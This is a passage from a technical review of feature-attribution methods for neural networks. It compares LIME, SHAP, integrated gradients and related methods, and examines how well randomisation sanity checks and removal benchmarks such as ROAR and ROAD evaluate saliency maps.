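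LIME's superpixel scores come closer to IG than to SmoothGrad. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) reports experiments in which LIME's score for a superpixel was similar to the sum of its pixels' IG scores, provided the model was smooth enough. Grouping pixels can help the two methods agree. For x₁ · x₂², they disagree if x₁ and x₂ are separate superpixels, but both give a score of 1 if x₁ and x₂ form one superpixel.

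Garreau and Mardaoui also analysed a non-smooth detector, which outputs 1 only if every pixel in some shape is bright enough. If the shape spans five superpixels, LIME gives each one a coefficient of about 1/16, while their Shapley values would be 1/5 each. IG software would return zeros, because the output jumps at the threshold and its slope is zero everywhere else.

### Different neighbourhoods

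Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, fitted eight methods into one scheme. In each, a linear model approximates the network on a set of altered inputs, which they call a neighbourhood. The methods differ in the neighbourhood and in whether the linear model has to match the network's outputs or its slopes:

| Neighbourhood | Match the outputs | Match the slopes |
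|---|---|---|
| Normal noise added to the input | C-LIME | SmoothGrad; the plain gradient as the noise shrinks to zero |
| The whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | – | IG; gradient times input if the factor stays close to 1 |
| Features switched on and off | LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion | – |

Guided Backprop, DeconvNet, Grad-CAM and DeepLIFT do not fit the scheme.

A linear model that is accurate in one neighbourhood can be inaccurate in another. The gradient of x₁ · x₂² at (1, 1) gives the approximation 1 + (x₁ − 1) + 2(x₂ − 1). At (0.9, 0.9) this predicts 0.7, close to the true 0.729, but at (0, 0) it predicts −2 instead of 0. The Shapley values give 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, which is exact at (0, 0) but predicts 0.9 at (0.9, 0.9). Han and colleagues prove a general version, which they call a no free lunch theorem. For any explanation of a nonlinear model, there is a neighbourhood where the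 explanation's error is at least a fixed amount. The theorem is limited because that neighbourhood may be far from the input.

Their experiments are more informative. They trained a network to predict a country's life expectancy from 20 statistics, then altered the features each method had ranked lowest, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, IG and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad did best. Choosing to test attributions by deleting features therefore partly determines which methods score best.

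Han and colleagues recommend methods that return a linear model's own weights, which for continuous inputs favours the gradient and SmoothGrad. This requirement is reasonable for someone who wants to predict the effect of a change, but poor for the investor who asks where the $115,000 came from, because the weights alone aren't enough to work that out.

They also conclude that none of the eight methods suits discrete inputs, such as operation codes. Gradient-based methods can avoid this problem by explaining each code's embedding, but a point halfway between two embeddings corresponds to no instruction.

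### DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP

Two hybrid methods use a network's backward pass to approximate Shapley values with far fewer computations than KernelSHAP. DeepSHAP applies DeepLIFT's Rescale rule and averages the result over several baselines. GradientSHAP averages integrated gradients over baselines drawn from the training data, using the sampling procedure of expected gradients.

Sarpong and Commey describe GradientSHAP as an estimator of the expected Shapley value, but this holds only where IG and Shapley values agree. For x₁ · x₂² at the input (1, 1) with a zero baseline, GradientSHAP's scores converge to (1/3, 2/3), while the Shapley values are (1/2, 1/2), so drawing more samples won't remove the difference.

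Despite its name, DeepSHAP can fail to give exact Shapley values even for a single ReLU. For ReLU(3x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1) with a zero baseline, the sum inside rises by 4, from −1 to 3, and the output rises by 3. The Rescale rule therefore multiplies the weights by 3/4 and gives (2.25, 0.75). The output is 2 with x₁ alone and 0 with x₂ alone, so the Shapley values are (2.5, 0.5). The error here is modest and leaves the ranking unchanged.

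### How much the methods disagree in practice

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, began by interviewing 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. Nearly all said that score sizes were not comparable between methods, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs.

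Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose one method's top four features are, in order, a, b, c and d, and another's are a, b, d and e. The two methods agree on the signs of a and d but not b. Their *feature agreement* is 3/4, because three features appear on both lists. Warnecke and colleagues had measured this kind of overlap on security systems. *Rank agreement* is 2/4, because only a and b hold the same position, and *sign agreement* is 2/4, for a and d. Only a matches in both rank and sign, so *signed rank agreement* is 1/4. The other two measures compare how the methods order a chosen set of features. *Rank correlation* runs from −1 to 1, and *pairwise rank agreement* is the share of pairs that both methods put in the same order.

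The study applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, IG and SmoothGrad. It used enough samples that taking more barely changed the scores, so random sampling probably explains little of the disagreement.

The main tabular datasets described criminal defendants (7 features) and loan applicants (20 features). The plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with IG, but methods from different pairs consistently agreed less strongly. We would expect this from the linear model, so part of the disagreement comes from comparing slopes with contributions. In further tests with up to 128 features, overall disagreement did not change drastically, though LIME and KernelSHAP agreed much less with the other methods on the largest set.

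A recurrent network classified news sentences by topic, with each word as a feature. Rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but this measure is very strict. If two lists are identical except that one has an extra word at the top, every later word moves down a place and rank agreement is zero. Feature agreement, which ignores order, reached 0.61 for the plain gradient and gradient times input. Gradient-based methods agreed more with each other than with the model-agnostic explainers. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, compared with 0.113 for KernelSHAP.

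On ResNet-18, a network that classifies photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when both scored the same image segments. IG and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001 when both scored individual pixels. But this measure counts every pixel equally, including the many that hardly matter, so two maps could highlight the same object and still correlate weakly. Krishna and colleagues did not compare gradient-based maps with LIME or KernelSHAP on images, so their study doesn't show whether the two families agree on photographs.

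### How practitioners choose

In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations of the network trained on the defendants' data. The pairs were chosen because their explanations disagreed. When participants saw a disagreement in a pair that included KernelSHAP, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time. They chose gradient times input in only 7% of such cases where it was in the pair.

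Their reasons had little to do with the particular network. A third were about a method's theory or how recently it was published, and 23% were based on the belief that LIME and SHAP are better for tabular data. Another 32% were that one explanation matched intuition better, which is a judgement of plausibility.

Fourteen participants said they had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven relied on personal rules of thumb, such as picking a favourite method, and five had no clear way to decide. Only two proposed measuring how well each explanation matched the model. The sample is small, but it suggests that many users do not treat choosing a method as choosing what to measure.

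### What to disclose

Sarpong and Commey, who also cite an impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues, argue that every attribution depends on assumptions and that researchers should publish them with the scores. They group these assumptions into five choices:

- **Value function:** what the output means when only some features are present, which depends on how the software fills in the rest.
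- **Reference:** the baseline, or the set of examples from which the software draws baselines.
- **Path:** the route from the baseline to the input, for methods such as IG.
- **Perturbation distribution:** which altered copies the method uses and how often each occurs, for methods such as LIME and RISE.
- **Conservation rule:** what the backward pass distributes from layer to layer, for LRP and DeepLIFT.

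Few methods involve all five. For IG on a malware detector, a useful description might be "scores for the malware logit, along a straight line from an all-zero embedding, with 300 steps". A description of KernelSHAP would include the background examples, how the instructions were grouped and the number of queries. "We used SHAP" is not enough, because KernelSHAP and GradientSHAP can give different scores for the same prediction even without sampling error.

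## Does an attribution change when the network's weights are randomised?

When two methods disagree about a prediction, there is usually no known correct explanation to check them against. But we can still detect a method that ignores what the network learned by replacing the trained weights with random numbers. If the heat map stays the same, it can't have depended on the training.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* proposes two tests based on this idea. The first re-initialises the weights layer by layer, starting nearest the output, until every layer is random. After each step, it compares the new map for an image with the original one. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and leaves the rest as trained.

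The second test trains a new network on the training images with shuffled labels until it predicts more than 95% of those labels correctly. The network can only do this by memorising them, so it does no better than guessing on new images. The test then compares this network's maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. If the maps for CT scans were the same whether the network was trained on correct or shuffled diagnoses, they couldn't be explaining how a scan relates to its diagnosis.

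The weight test covered Inception v3, trained on ImageNet photographs, and small networks trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing). The label test used only the small networks. Four numbers measured how similar two maps were:

- the rank correlation of the signed scores
- the rank correlation of their absolute values
- the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical
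- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two pictures (HOG)

A gradient map compared with pure noise scored almost exactly zero on all four.

### What changed and what didn't

| Method | Weights randomised | Labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | map changes | map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | map changes | map becomes more disconnected |
| IG, gradient times input | object still visible, signs scrambled | digit still visible, many signs change |
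| Guided Backprop | almost no change | some change, but most of the digit still gets positive scores |
| Guided Grad-CAM | almost no change | – |

One of the networks estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the skeleton. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network was almost indistinguishable from its map for the same network with completely random weights, so a doctor could not have told from the map whether the network had learned anything.

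In the IG and gradient times input maps for a photograph of a junco, the bird's shape was still recognisable after several blocks of Inception v3 had random weights. But the signed rank correlation with the original maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

Grad-CAM's pass is less clear than the table suggests. *Sanity Checks* concluded that its maps were sensitive to the weights, yet on Inception v3 its SSIM scores stayed among the highest, alongside those of Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM. Whether a method passes can therefore depend on which similarity measure we use.

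### Why the bird stays visible

IG and gradient times input multiply a quantity that depends on the weights by one that doesn't. Suppose four pixels have brightnesses of 0, 0, 0.2 and 1, where 0 is black. The trained network's slopes are (2, −1, 1.5, 3) and a random network's are (−1, 3, 2.5, −2). Gradient times input gives (0, 0, 0.3, 3) for the trained network and (0, 0, 0.5, −2) for the random one. If we ignore the signs, both lists rank the pixels in the same order, so their rank correlation is 1, although the slopes have little in common. With the signs kept, the correlation is −0.33.

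A heat map that shows absolute values therefore looks much like the input image whatever the weights are. The effect is strongest for images such as MNIST digits, where most pixels are exactly zero.

Guided Backprop doesn't multiply by the input, so its failure needs another explanation. *Sanity Checks* compares it to an edge detector, which marks sharp changes in brightness and uses neither a network nor training data. For three photographs, the edge detector's output looked very similar to some methods' maps, especially those of Guided Backprop and its variants. A viewer who sees the outline of a bird in a map may assume that the network recognised the bird by its outline, even though the edge detector would have drawn the same outline.

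A tiny network shows how edges can appear in an attribution map without any training. It slides one 3 × 3 filter over the image, applies a ReLU at each position and adds up the results. The slope at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are on. Where the picture is uniform, all nine are on or all nine are off, so the slope is either the sum of the nine weights or zero. Near an edge, some are on and others off, and the slope differs from the slopes around it. This happens even if the filter's weights are random. *Sanity Checks* tentatively suggests that the same principle extends to deeper networks, but the principle can't fully explain their maps, because the plain gradient of a deep network did change when its weights were randomised.

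### Signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), two of IG's inventors, defended the method in *A Note about*. They were replying to an earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, which had compared the absolute values of IG's scores on MNIST and found that they barely changed when the weights were randomised. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, and IG with a black baseline gives every one of them a score of zero. These shared zeros push the rank correlation between the two networks' scores towards 1, whatever the networks compute.

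When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation dropped to about 0.4 once the output layer was randomised. Multiplying the same image by two unrelated lists of random numbers gave roughly the same correlation (0.424), so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to zero. They also noted that IG's scores sum to the change in the output, and that this sum shrank towards zero as more of the network was randomised. The shrinkage isn't visible in heat maps because software rescales each one to fill the same range of colours.

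*Sanity Checks*, which replaced the workshop paper, also reported the signed correlations, but argued that viewers don't perceive properties such as completeness in a picture. Sundararajan and Taly had already agreed that people use the pictures rather than the numbers, and that the pictures needed more work. They added that they had not shown IG to be trustworthy. Both sides therefore accept that IG's signed scores depend on the weights, and that the usual picture can hide that dependence.

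Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, measured the effect of the multiplier by removing it. On Inception, IG without the multiplier had about half the SSIM of ordinary IG after randomisation, and its maps looked random from the third randomisation step onwards. They advise users to compare maps with and without the multiplier.

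They then ran the weight test on BERT, a language model they had trained to tell positive from negative sentences. The similarity between the original and randomised scores was close to zero, with or without the multiplier. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding, and positive and negative scores tend to cancel, so the word scores keep little of the input's pattern.

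Kokhlikyan and colleagues conclude that attributions are more sensitive to the weights for text than for images. Part of that difference may come from their measures, because they used SSIM for images and cosine similarity, which accounts for sign, for text. Their signed rank correlations for images were also close to zero.

### Does the task decide the result?

An MNIST image contains only a digit. A saliency map for a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map for a network with random weights may highlight it too, because there is nothing else to respond to. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the two maps can therefore look alike even when the method is not at fault. They suspect a similar problem with ImageNet, where photographs often show one centred object.

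Researchers designed tasks in which a trained network should rely on a particular part of the image that a random network should not favour. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each image contained two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. Guided Backprop's map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while its map for a random network covered both photographs. The plain gradient showed the same difference.

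These examples show that Guided Backprop does sometimes depend on the weights. But most users have ordinary photographs, and on those its map may look the same for a trained network and a random one. Yona and Greenfeld also judged the maps only by eye. They conclude that the test may be too weak to choose between methods, since both methods pass once the task is suitable.

The result also depends on the network. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, applied Guided Backprop, IG and their SmoothGrad versions to three networks that locate objects in photographs. They scored how visibly the maps changed when the weights were randomised. All four methods scored 7 on EfficientDet-D0 and 5 on SSD. On Faster R-CNN, IG scored 5 but Guided Backprop only 1, because its maps turned into similar checkerboard patterns. EfficientDet-D0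 has no ReLUs, which are where Guided Backprop modifies the gradient, so on that network it is the same as the plain gradient. The scores are subjective and come from 15 detections, but they suggest that passing on one network doesn't mean a method will pass on another.

### Noise gets the best score

A method that ignored the network and returned fresh random numbers each time would do extremely well on the weight test, because its maps would never resemble each other. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, prove this for SSIM. One factor in the SSIM of two patches A and B is

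(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. For unrelated noise the covariance is zero, which makes the factor close to zero. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so they may score well partly for that reason.

Binder and colleagues noticed the problem when they compared the weight test with a blurring test. The blurring test blurs the regions a method ranks highest and measures how far the network's output falls. Guided Backprop and several versions of LRP did substantially better on it than the gradient, gradient times input and IG, although Guided Backprop does worse than all three on the weight test. Five of the six authors had helped develop LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but the argument about noise still holds.

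They also object to randomising from the top down. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no choice of weights above them can make the output depend on it, so a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strong activations also tend to stay influential after the weights are randomised. Suppose 100 units have activations ten times as large as those of 100 others. If we draw the next layer's weights from a normal distribution centred on zero, the weaker group's total contribution is larger in absolute value only about 6% of the time. In networks with skip connections, which copy activations past a layer, randomising that layer may leave the output largely unchanged.

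This explains why a faithful map might change only a little while some trained layers remain. But the network had no trained layers left when Guided Backprop mapped the X-ray, so the explanation doesn't apply to that map.

Binder and colleagues would keep the test only as a yes-or-no check that the weights have some effect on the attribution, and even that check requires a cutoff. *Evaluating the overall sensitivity of saliency-based explanation methods* (2023) counts a method as sensitive to a layer if randomising that layer brings the SSIM between the original and new maps below 0.99. A map could meet this criterion and still look much like the original.

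A method can also pass this test when its explanations are completely wrong. Reversing the sign of every score from a passing method gives scores that change exactly as much as the originals when the weights change. The reversed method therefore passes too, even though it presents evidence for the class as evidence against it.

### Repaired versions of the test

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. One of them, Smooth MPRT (model parameter randomisation test), averages each method's maps over 50 noisy copies of the input before comparing them, and randomises the network from the bottom up. Gradient-based methods did worse than before, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument, while Guided Backprop's result barely changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16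 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. Either noise explains only a small part of the gap, or averaging leaves much of the noise in the maps.

Efficient MPRT randomises the whole network at once and doesn't compare the maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's scores into bins and calculates the entropy ξ, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over many bins. The result is

(ξ after − ξ before) / ξ before

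If randomisation raises the entropy from 2.0 to 2.5, for example, the method scores 0.25. Pure noise has about the same entropy both times and scores about zero, so it no longer gets the best score. However, the bins don't record where the attribution scores are in the image, so a map whose highlights all moved from the bird to the sky could also score zero. Hedström and colleagues found no method that consistently beat the others across their image tasks. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) has since used this version for aerial and satellite images.

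*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) treats the backward pass of gradients and a form of LRP as a set of routes from the output to the input, each with a probability, and measures how far those probabilities shift when the weights change. After full randomisation, the routes differed about as much as those of unrelated random networks. Yet on a vision transformer, the LRP maps still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in magnitude with the originals. Much of the change in the calculation disappeared when the method reduced it to one score per pixel.

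### Have LIME, SHAP and occlusion taken the test?

Researchers have mostly run these tests on gradient-based methods. *Sanity Checks* included one method that alters the input, but it uses gradients to find the best alteration, so it isn't model-agnostic. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) randomised a simple network trained on artificial images and reported that the maps degraded completely for its own Shapley-based explainer and every method it compared. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) shuffled the weights from the top down, from the bottom up and one layer at a time. In both the top-down and bottom-up tests, the maps from its model-agnostic explainer lost their structure as soon as the first layer was randomised.

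Model-agnostic explainers can produce maps that look unchanged after the weights are randomised, although we would expect them to pass the randomisation test because they use only the network's outputs, which do change. If occlusion hides pixels by painting them black, a pixel that was already black scores zero whatever the weights are. LIME's superpixels come from the photograph, so their borders follow the bird even when the network is random.

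LIME and KernelSHAP can also pass the randomisation test too easily, because their scores vary between runs on the same network. A fair test would run the explainer twice on the trained network and count only change beyond the difference between those runs as an effect of the weights.

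## What happens when the inputs ranked most important are removed?

An attribution method can depend on the network's weights and still highlight the wrong pixels. Removal tests check for this by deleting the features that the method ranks highest and measuring how far the network's output or accuracy falls.

### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve plots the network's output as the features of an input are replaced one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring one. The deletion score is the average of those outputs, or the area under the curve. A good ranking makes the output fall early, so a lower score is better. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced input and restores the features in the same order, so a higher score is better.

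The three-superpixel example used earlier to explain LIME and SHAP also shows how removing inputs changes the output. The output was 0.9 with A and B visible, 0.6 with only A, 0.2 with only B and 0.1 with neither, and C had no effect.

| Ranking | Outputs during deletion | Deletion score | Outputs during insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.13 | 0.6, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.80 |
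| C, B, A | 0.9, 0.6, 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.40 |

A removal test depends only on the order of the scores. Occlusion gave these superpixels 0.7, 0.3 and 0, while their Shapley values were 0.6, 0.2 and 0. Both lists produce the same curves, so the test can't show which one divides the credit better.

These tests take little compute because they need only forward passes through the original network. However, the output may fall only because the altered image looks unnatural. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* by replacing a random 90% of the pixels in each ImageNet photograph with the average colour. The accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used image network, fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but new networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. Most of the information about the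 class was therefore still in the pictures, and the original network failed mainly because it had never seen pictures like them.

Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2019) instead deleted the lowest-ranked pixels first in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning*. They cite earlier evidence that deleting the highest-ranked pixels first makes a random ranking look about as good as a real one. Starting with the lowest-ranked pixels keeps the image natural for longer, but it tests whether those pixels are unimportant and provides little evidence about the order of the high-scoring ones.

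### Remove and retrain

Hooker and colleagues proposed a different remedy, called ROAR (remove and retrain):

1. Train a ResNet-50 and compute an attribution for every training image and every test image.
2. In each image, replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
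4. Train five such networks for each setting and average their accuracies.

The new networks are trained on images with missing pixels, so a fall in accuracy should mean that the missing pixels carried information. Lower accuracy is therefore evidence that the method ranked the pixels well.

The experiment used ImageNet, Food-101 (photographs of dishes) and Birdsnap (photographs of birds). It tested 18 estimators, most of which used the plain gradient, IG or Guided Backprop, either alone, squared, or combined over 15 noisy copies of the image. Two controls, a random ranking and an edge detector, did not use the network. Counting a version that kept the top pixels instead of removing them, the experiment used 540 altered datasets and 2,700 trained networks.

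These are the accuracies after removing 90% of the pixels:

| Ranking | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 84.54% | 66.65% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% | 38.12% |
| Edge detector | 65.94% | 69.58% | 44.33% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% | 56.08% |
| IG | 68.20% | 80.87% | 60.30% |
| Guided Backprop | 70.38% | 75.69% | 59.76% |
| SmoothGrad-Squared of the gradient | 11.09% | 8.34% | 12.40% |
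| VarGrad of the gradient | 10.41% | 15.69% | 9.23% |

The plain gradient, IG and Guided Backprop all did worse than random. Hooker and colleagues say this held at every level of removal, but in their own results Guided Backprop did slightly better than random at 10% removal on all three datasets. Ordinary SmoothGrad did even worse than these methods on Birdsnap. After the 90% of pixels it ranked highest were removed, accuracy was still 65.02%, almost as high as on untouched photographs.

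Part of the reason is the sign of the scores. The three basic methods ranked pixels from the most positive score to the most negative, so a pixel with a large negative score counted as unimportant. Squaring the scores ranks the pixels by absolute value, and all three methods then did slightly better than random. The usual saliency map also takes absolute values, so the rows for the three basic methods slightly understate its performance. Even so, this is a poor result for methods that have access to all the network's weights.

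SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad performed similarly because they differ only by the square of the average gradient, which Hooker and colleagues found to be relatively small for many images. It was less clear why both did so well. In the altered photographs, they seemed to remove whole objects, whereas the other methods removed scattered pixels.

### A different network

ROAR measures the accuracy of newly trained networks, not of the network that the attributions explain. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too.

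A test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the label. The test removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 were gone.

I'm less sure than they are that this vindicates ROAR. In their formula, all 16 features share a source of noise, so a linear model can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel noise in the other four. The original model probably relied on these 12 features, and removing them disrupted it. The retrained model cancelled the noise another way. ROAR correctly showed that the 12 features aren't needed for prediction, but not whether the original model used them.

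Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two features carry the same information and the original network uses only one, removing that one won't lower the new network's accuracy. Partly for this reason, Hooker and colleagues test several levels of removal, expecting accuracy to fall sharply once all copies of the information are removed.

The new network can also learn from the pattern of missing pixels. If a method highlights the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a bird-shaped gap. Random removal leaves no such clue, which may be why three real methods did worse than random. The results from keeping the top pixels instead fit this explanation. When the images retained only the top 10%, accuracy on Birdsnap was 37.24% for the random ranking, 55.03% for VarGrad of the gradient and 62.64% for IG. So IG did much worse than random when its top pixels were removed and much better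 when they were kept. Those pixels may carry plenty of information that other pixels duplicate, or their positions may show the bird's shape. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities. Hooker and colleagues preferred the removal version because it produced larger differences between the methods.

### The bias towards blurry maps

Khakzar and colleagues repeated ROAR on Birdsnap and on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. They noticed that removing the half of the pixels ranked highest in Grad-CAM's smooth maps covered the object's main features, while removing the half ranked highest by the plain gradient or IG left the object recognisable. A coarse version of their own method also did better than a fine-grained one. They attributed this to gaps in the fine-grained map that left parts of the object visible.

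Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found the same thing on CIFAR-10 in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*. Grad-CAM slightly outperformed their new method, but the results were about equal after they smoothed the new method's maps.

Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, isolated the effect with two rankings that know nothing about the network or the image. One removes pixels at random, and the other removes a single random rectangle of the same total area. After retraining on CUB-200, another set of bird photographs, accuracy was:

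| Area removed | Random pixels | Random rectangle |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75.56% | 65.86% |
| 30% | 72.69% | 43.84% |
| 50% | 70.99% | 28.15% |
| 70% | 67.72% | 17.05% |
| 90% | 61.95% | 5.33% |

ROAR would rate the rectangle as an excellent explanation even though it explains nothing, because the rectangle hides most of the bird, while removing scattered pixels leaves the bird grainy but complete. Random pixels are therefore too weak a control for any method that produces blotchy maps. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tended to remove whole objects, so their large lead over random pixels may come partly from the shape of what they removed.

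Song and colleagues then blurred real attribution maps with either a Gaussian filter, which averages neighbouring scores, or max-pooling, which replaces each score with the largest one nearby. They ran 81 comparisons across three datasets, three levels of removal and nine kinds of map, including controls. Gaussian blurring improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them and max-pooling in 74. The results were inconclusive only for Grad-CAM, probably because its maps were already smooth. The comparisons aren't independent and some of the differences were small, but blurring improved the results so consistently that the effect is hard to dismiss.

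The blurring had no access to the network, so by the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, it couldn't add information about the network to the map. Song and colleagues conclude that a better ROAR score doesn't by itself show that a map is more informative about the network.

The theorem alone doesn't prove that the blurred maps are worse explanations, because the quality of a ranking doesn't depend only on how much information it contains. Reversing the order of all the scores, for example, preserves the information but makes the ranking useless. Averaging adds no information but can make a noisy measurement more accurate, so blurring might improve some rankings by reducing noise. The random rectangle is the stronger evidence, because it has no noisy measurement to improve.

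An example from the same paper shows how a ranking can score better on ROAR by ignoring the network. Two features, x₁ and x₂, are independent coin flips, and the label always equals x₁. One network relies on x₁. Another relies on x₂, so it is right only half the time. A faithful method ranks x₁ first for the first network and x₂ first for the second. If we remove the top feature and retrain, accuracy is 50% in the first case and 100% in the second, where x₁ is still available, for an average of 75%. A method that always ranks x₁ first averages 50%, and ROAR counts the lower accuracy as better.

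If we replace both scores with their sum and subtract a tiny amount from the second, x₁ ranks first for both networks, so accuracy after retraining is always 50%. The new scores do better on ROAR, even though they are identical for the two networks and no longer show which feature each one uses. A method does well on ROAR by finding features that predict the label, but a faithful explanation of a bad network may not contain any such features.

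### ROAD

In 2022, Rong and colleagues introduced ROAD (remove and debias), a variant of the test that changes how it removes pixels so that the shape of the missing region leaks less information.

Blurred maps still usually score better under ROAD. When Song and colleagues repeated their experiment with it, Gaussian blurring improved the average result in 78 of 81 comparisons and max-pooling in 76. ROAD still uses the attribution map to choose which pixels to remove, so a blotchy map still leads to the removal of large connected regions. Song and colleagues don't recommend abandoning ROAR or ROAD, but they advise researchers to report each map's smoothness alongside its score. In their ROAR experiments, smoothness alone accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between unblurred maps.

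### The replacement value

Every removal test has to replace the removed pixels with something, and this choice affects the result much as the choice of baseline affects IG. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They replaced the pixels with noise, a single colour, material from nearby parts of the image, or versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on which replacement they used.

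The instability appears even in a linear model. Picard and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG, occlusion and RISE all get the best possible deletion score if the test sets features to zero. In the earlier example of two investments, setting x₁ to zero lowers the output by $105,000 and setting x₂ to zero lowers it by only $10,000, so the best ranking puts x₁ first. If the test instead takes a random amount of up to a dollar from each investment, the output falls more for x₂ because its slope is steeper, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad give the best ranking.

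Picard and colleagues state the second result for noise that is always added, which can't be right as written. Adding money raises the output, so the ranking that starts with the smallest slope would get the lowest deletion score. The result holds if the test subtracts the noise instead. In either case, the best ranking depends on slopes when the test uses noise and on contributions when it uses zeros. Both winning groups include gradient-based methods, and the group that wins with zeros also includes two model-agnostic methods.

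Insertion gave much more stable rankings than deletion on ResNet-50, but this stability may mostly reflect how the network handles unusual images. An insertion curve starts from a fully replaced image, and about 80% of the score came from images that were unusual, meaning far from the nearest training image in the network's internal features. Most of the deletion score came from images that were still fairly normal by this measure.

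None of the replacements that Picard and colleagues tried for the deleted pixels both removed the information and kept the image natural. A fully grey or noisy image isn't neutral either, because the network confidently assigned a class to most of the replacement images. A generative model can fill the gap more realistically, but it can also put the evidence back. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, and the generative model replaces the deleted snow with more snow, the classifier's output won't fall and a faithful attribution will fail the test.

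They propose searching for an image that makes the features entering the network's last layer as close to zero as possible, then filling the gaps with pieces of that image. This filling removed more information than the standard ones while staying closer to the training data. However, researchers have to construct a new image for every network they test.

### The same output by another route

If a network normally recognises a car by its wheels but still classifies a photograph as "car" when most of the pixels are hidden, it may be using entirely different internal features. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, call this pathway rerouting. Insertion and deletion scores depend only on the network's output, so they can't detect it.

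Zhang and McMillan built a method that adjusts a map until its insertion score is as high as possible. On ResNet-50 with ImageNet photographs, it scored 0.849, compared with 0.566 for the best existing method they tested. The maps were fragmented patches. When given an entirely black image, the same procedure still produced patterns that made convolutional networks predict the requested class for 92.8% to 100% of the targets. Since the image was blank, the evidence for the class came from the masking itself.

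They also tested whether the network used its normal features to classify the masked photographs. Using the original photograph, they switched off channels near the end of the network, each time picking the one whose removal lowered the class probability most, until the probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. On ResNet-50, existing methods kept 38% to 46% of their insertion scores, while the optimised maps kept 82%. Switching off the same number of random channels barely changed any method's score, so the large falls came from losing those particular channels.

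Constraining the optimiser to keep internal activations close to their original values largely solved the problem. The strictest version of the constraint lowered the insertion score from 0.849 to 0.590 and the share that survived from 82% to 42%. For black images on ResNet-50, the success rate fell from 97.1% to 0.1%.

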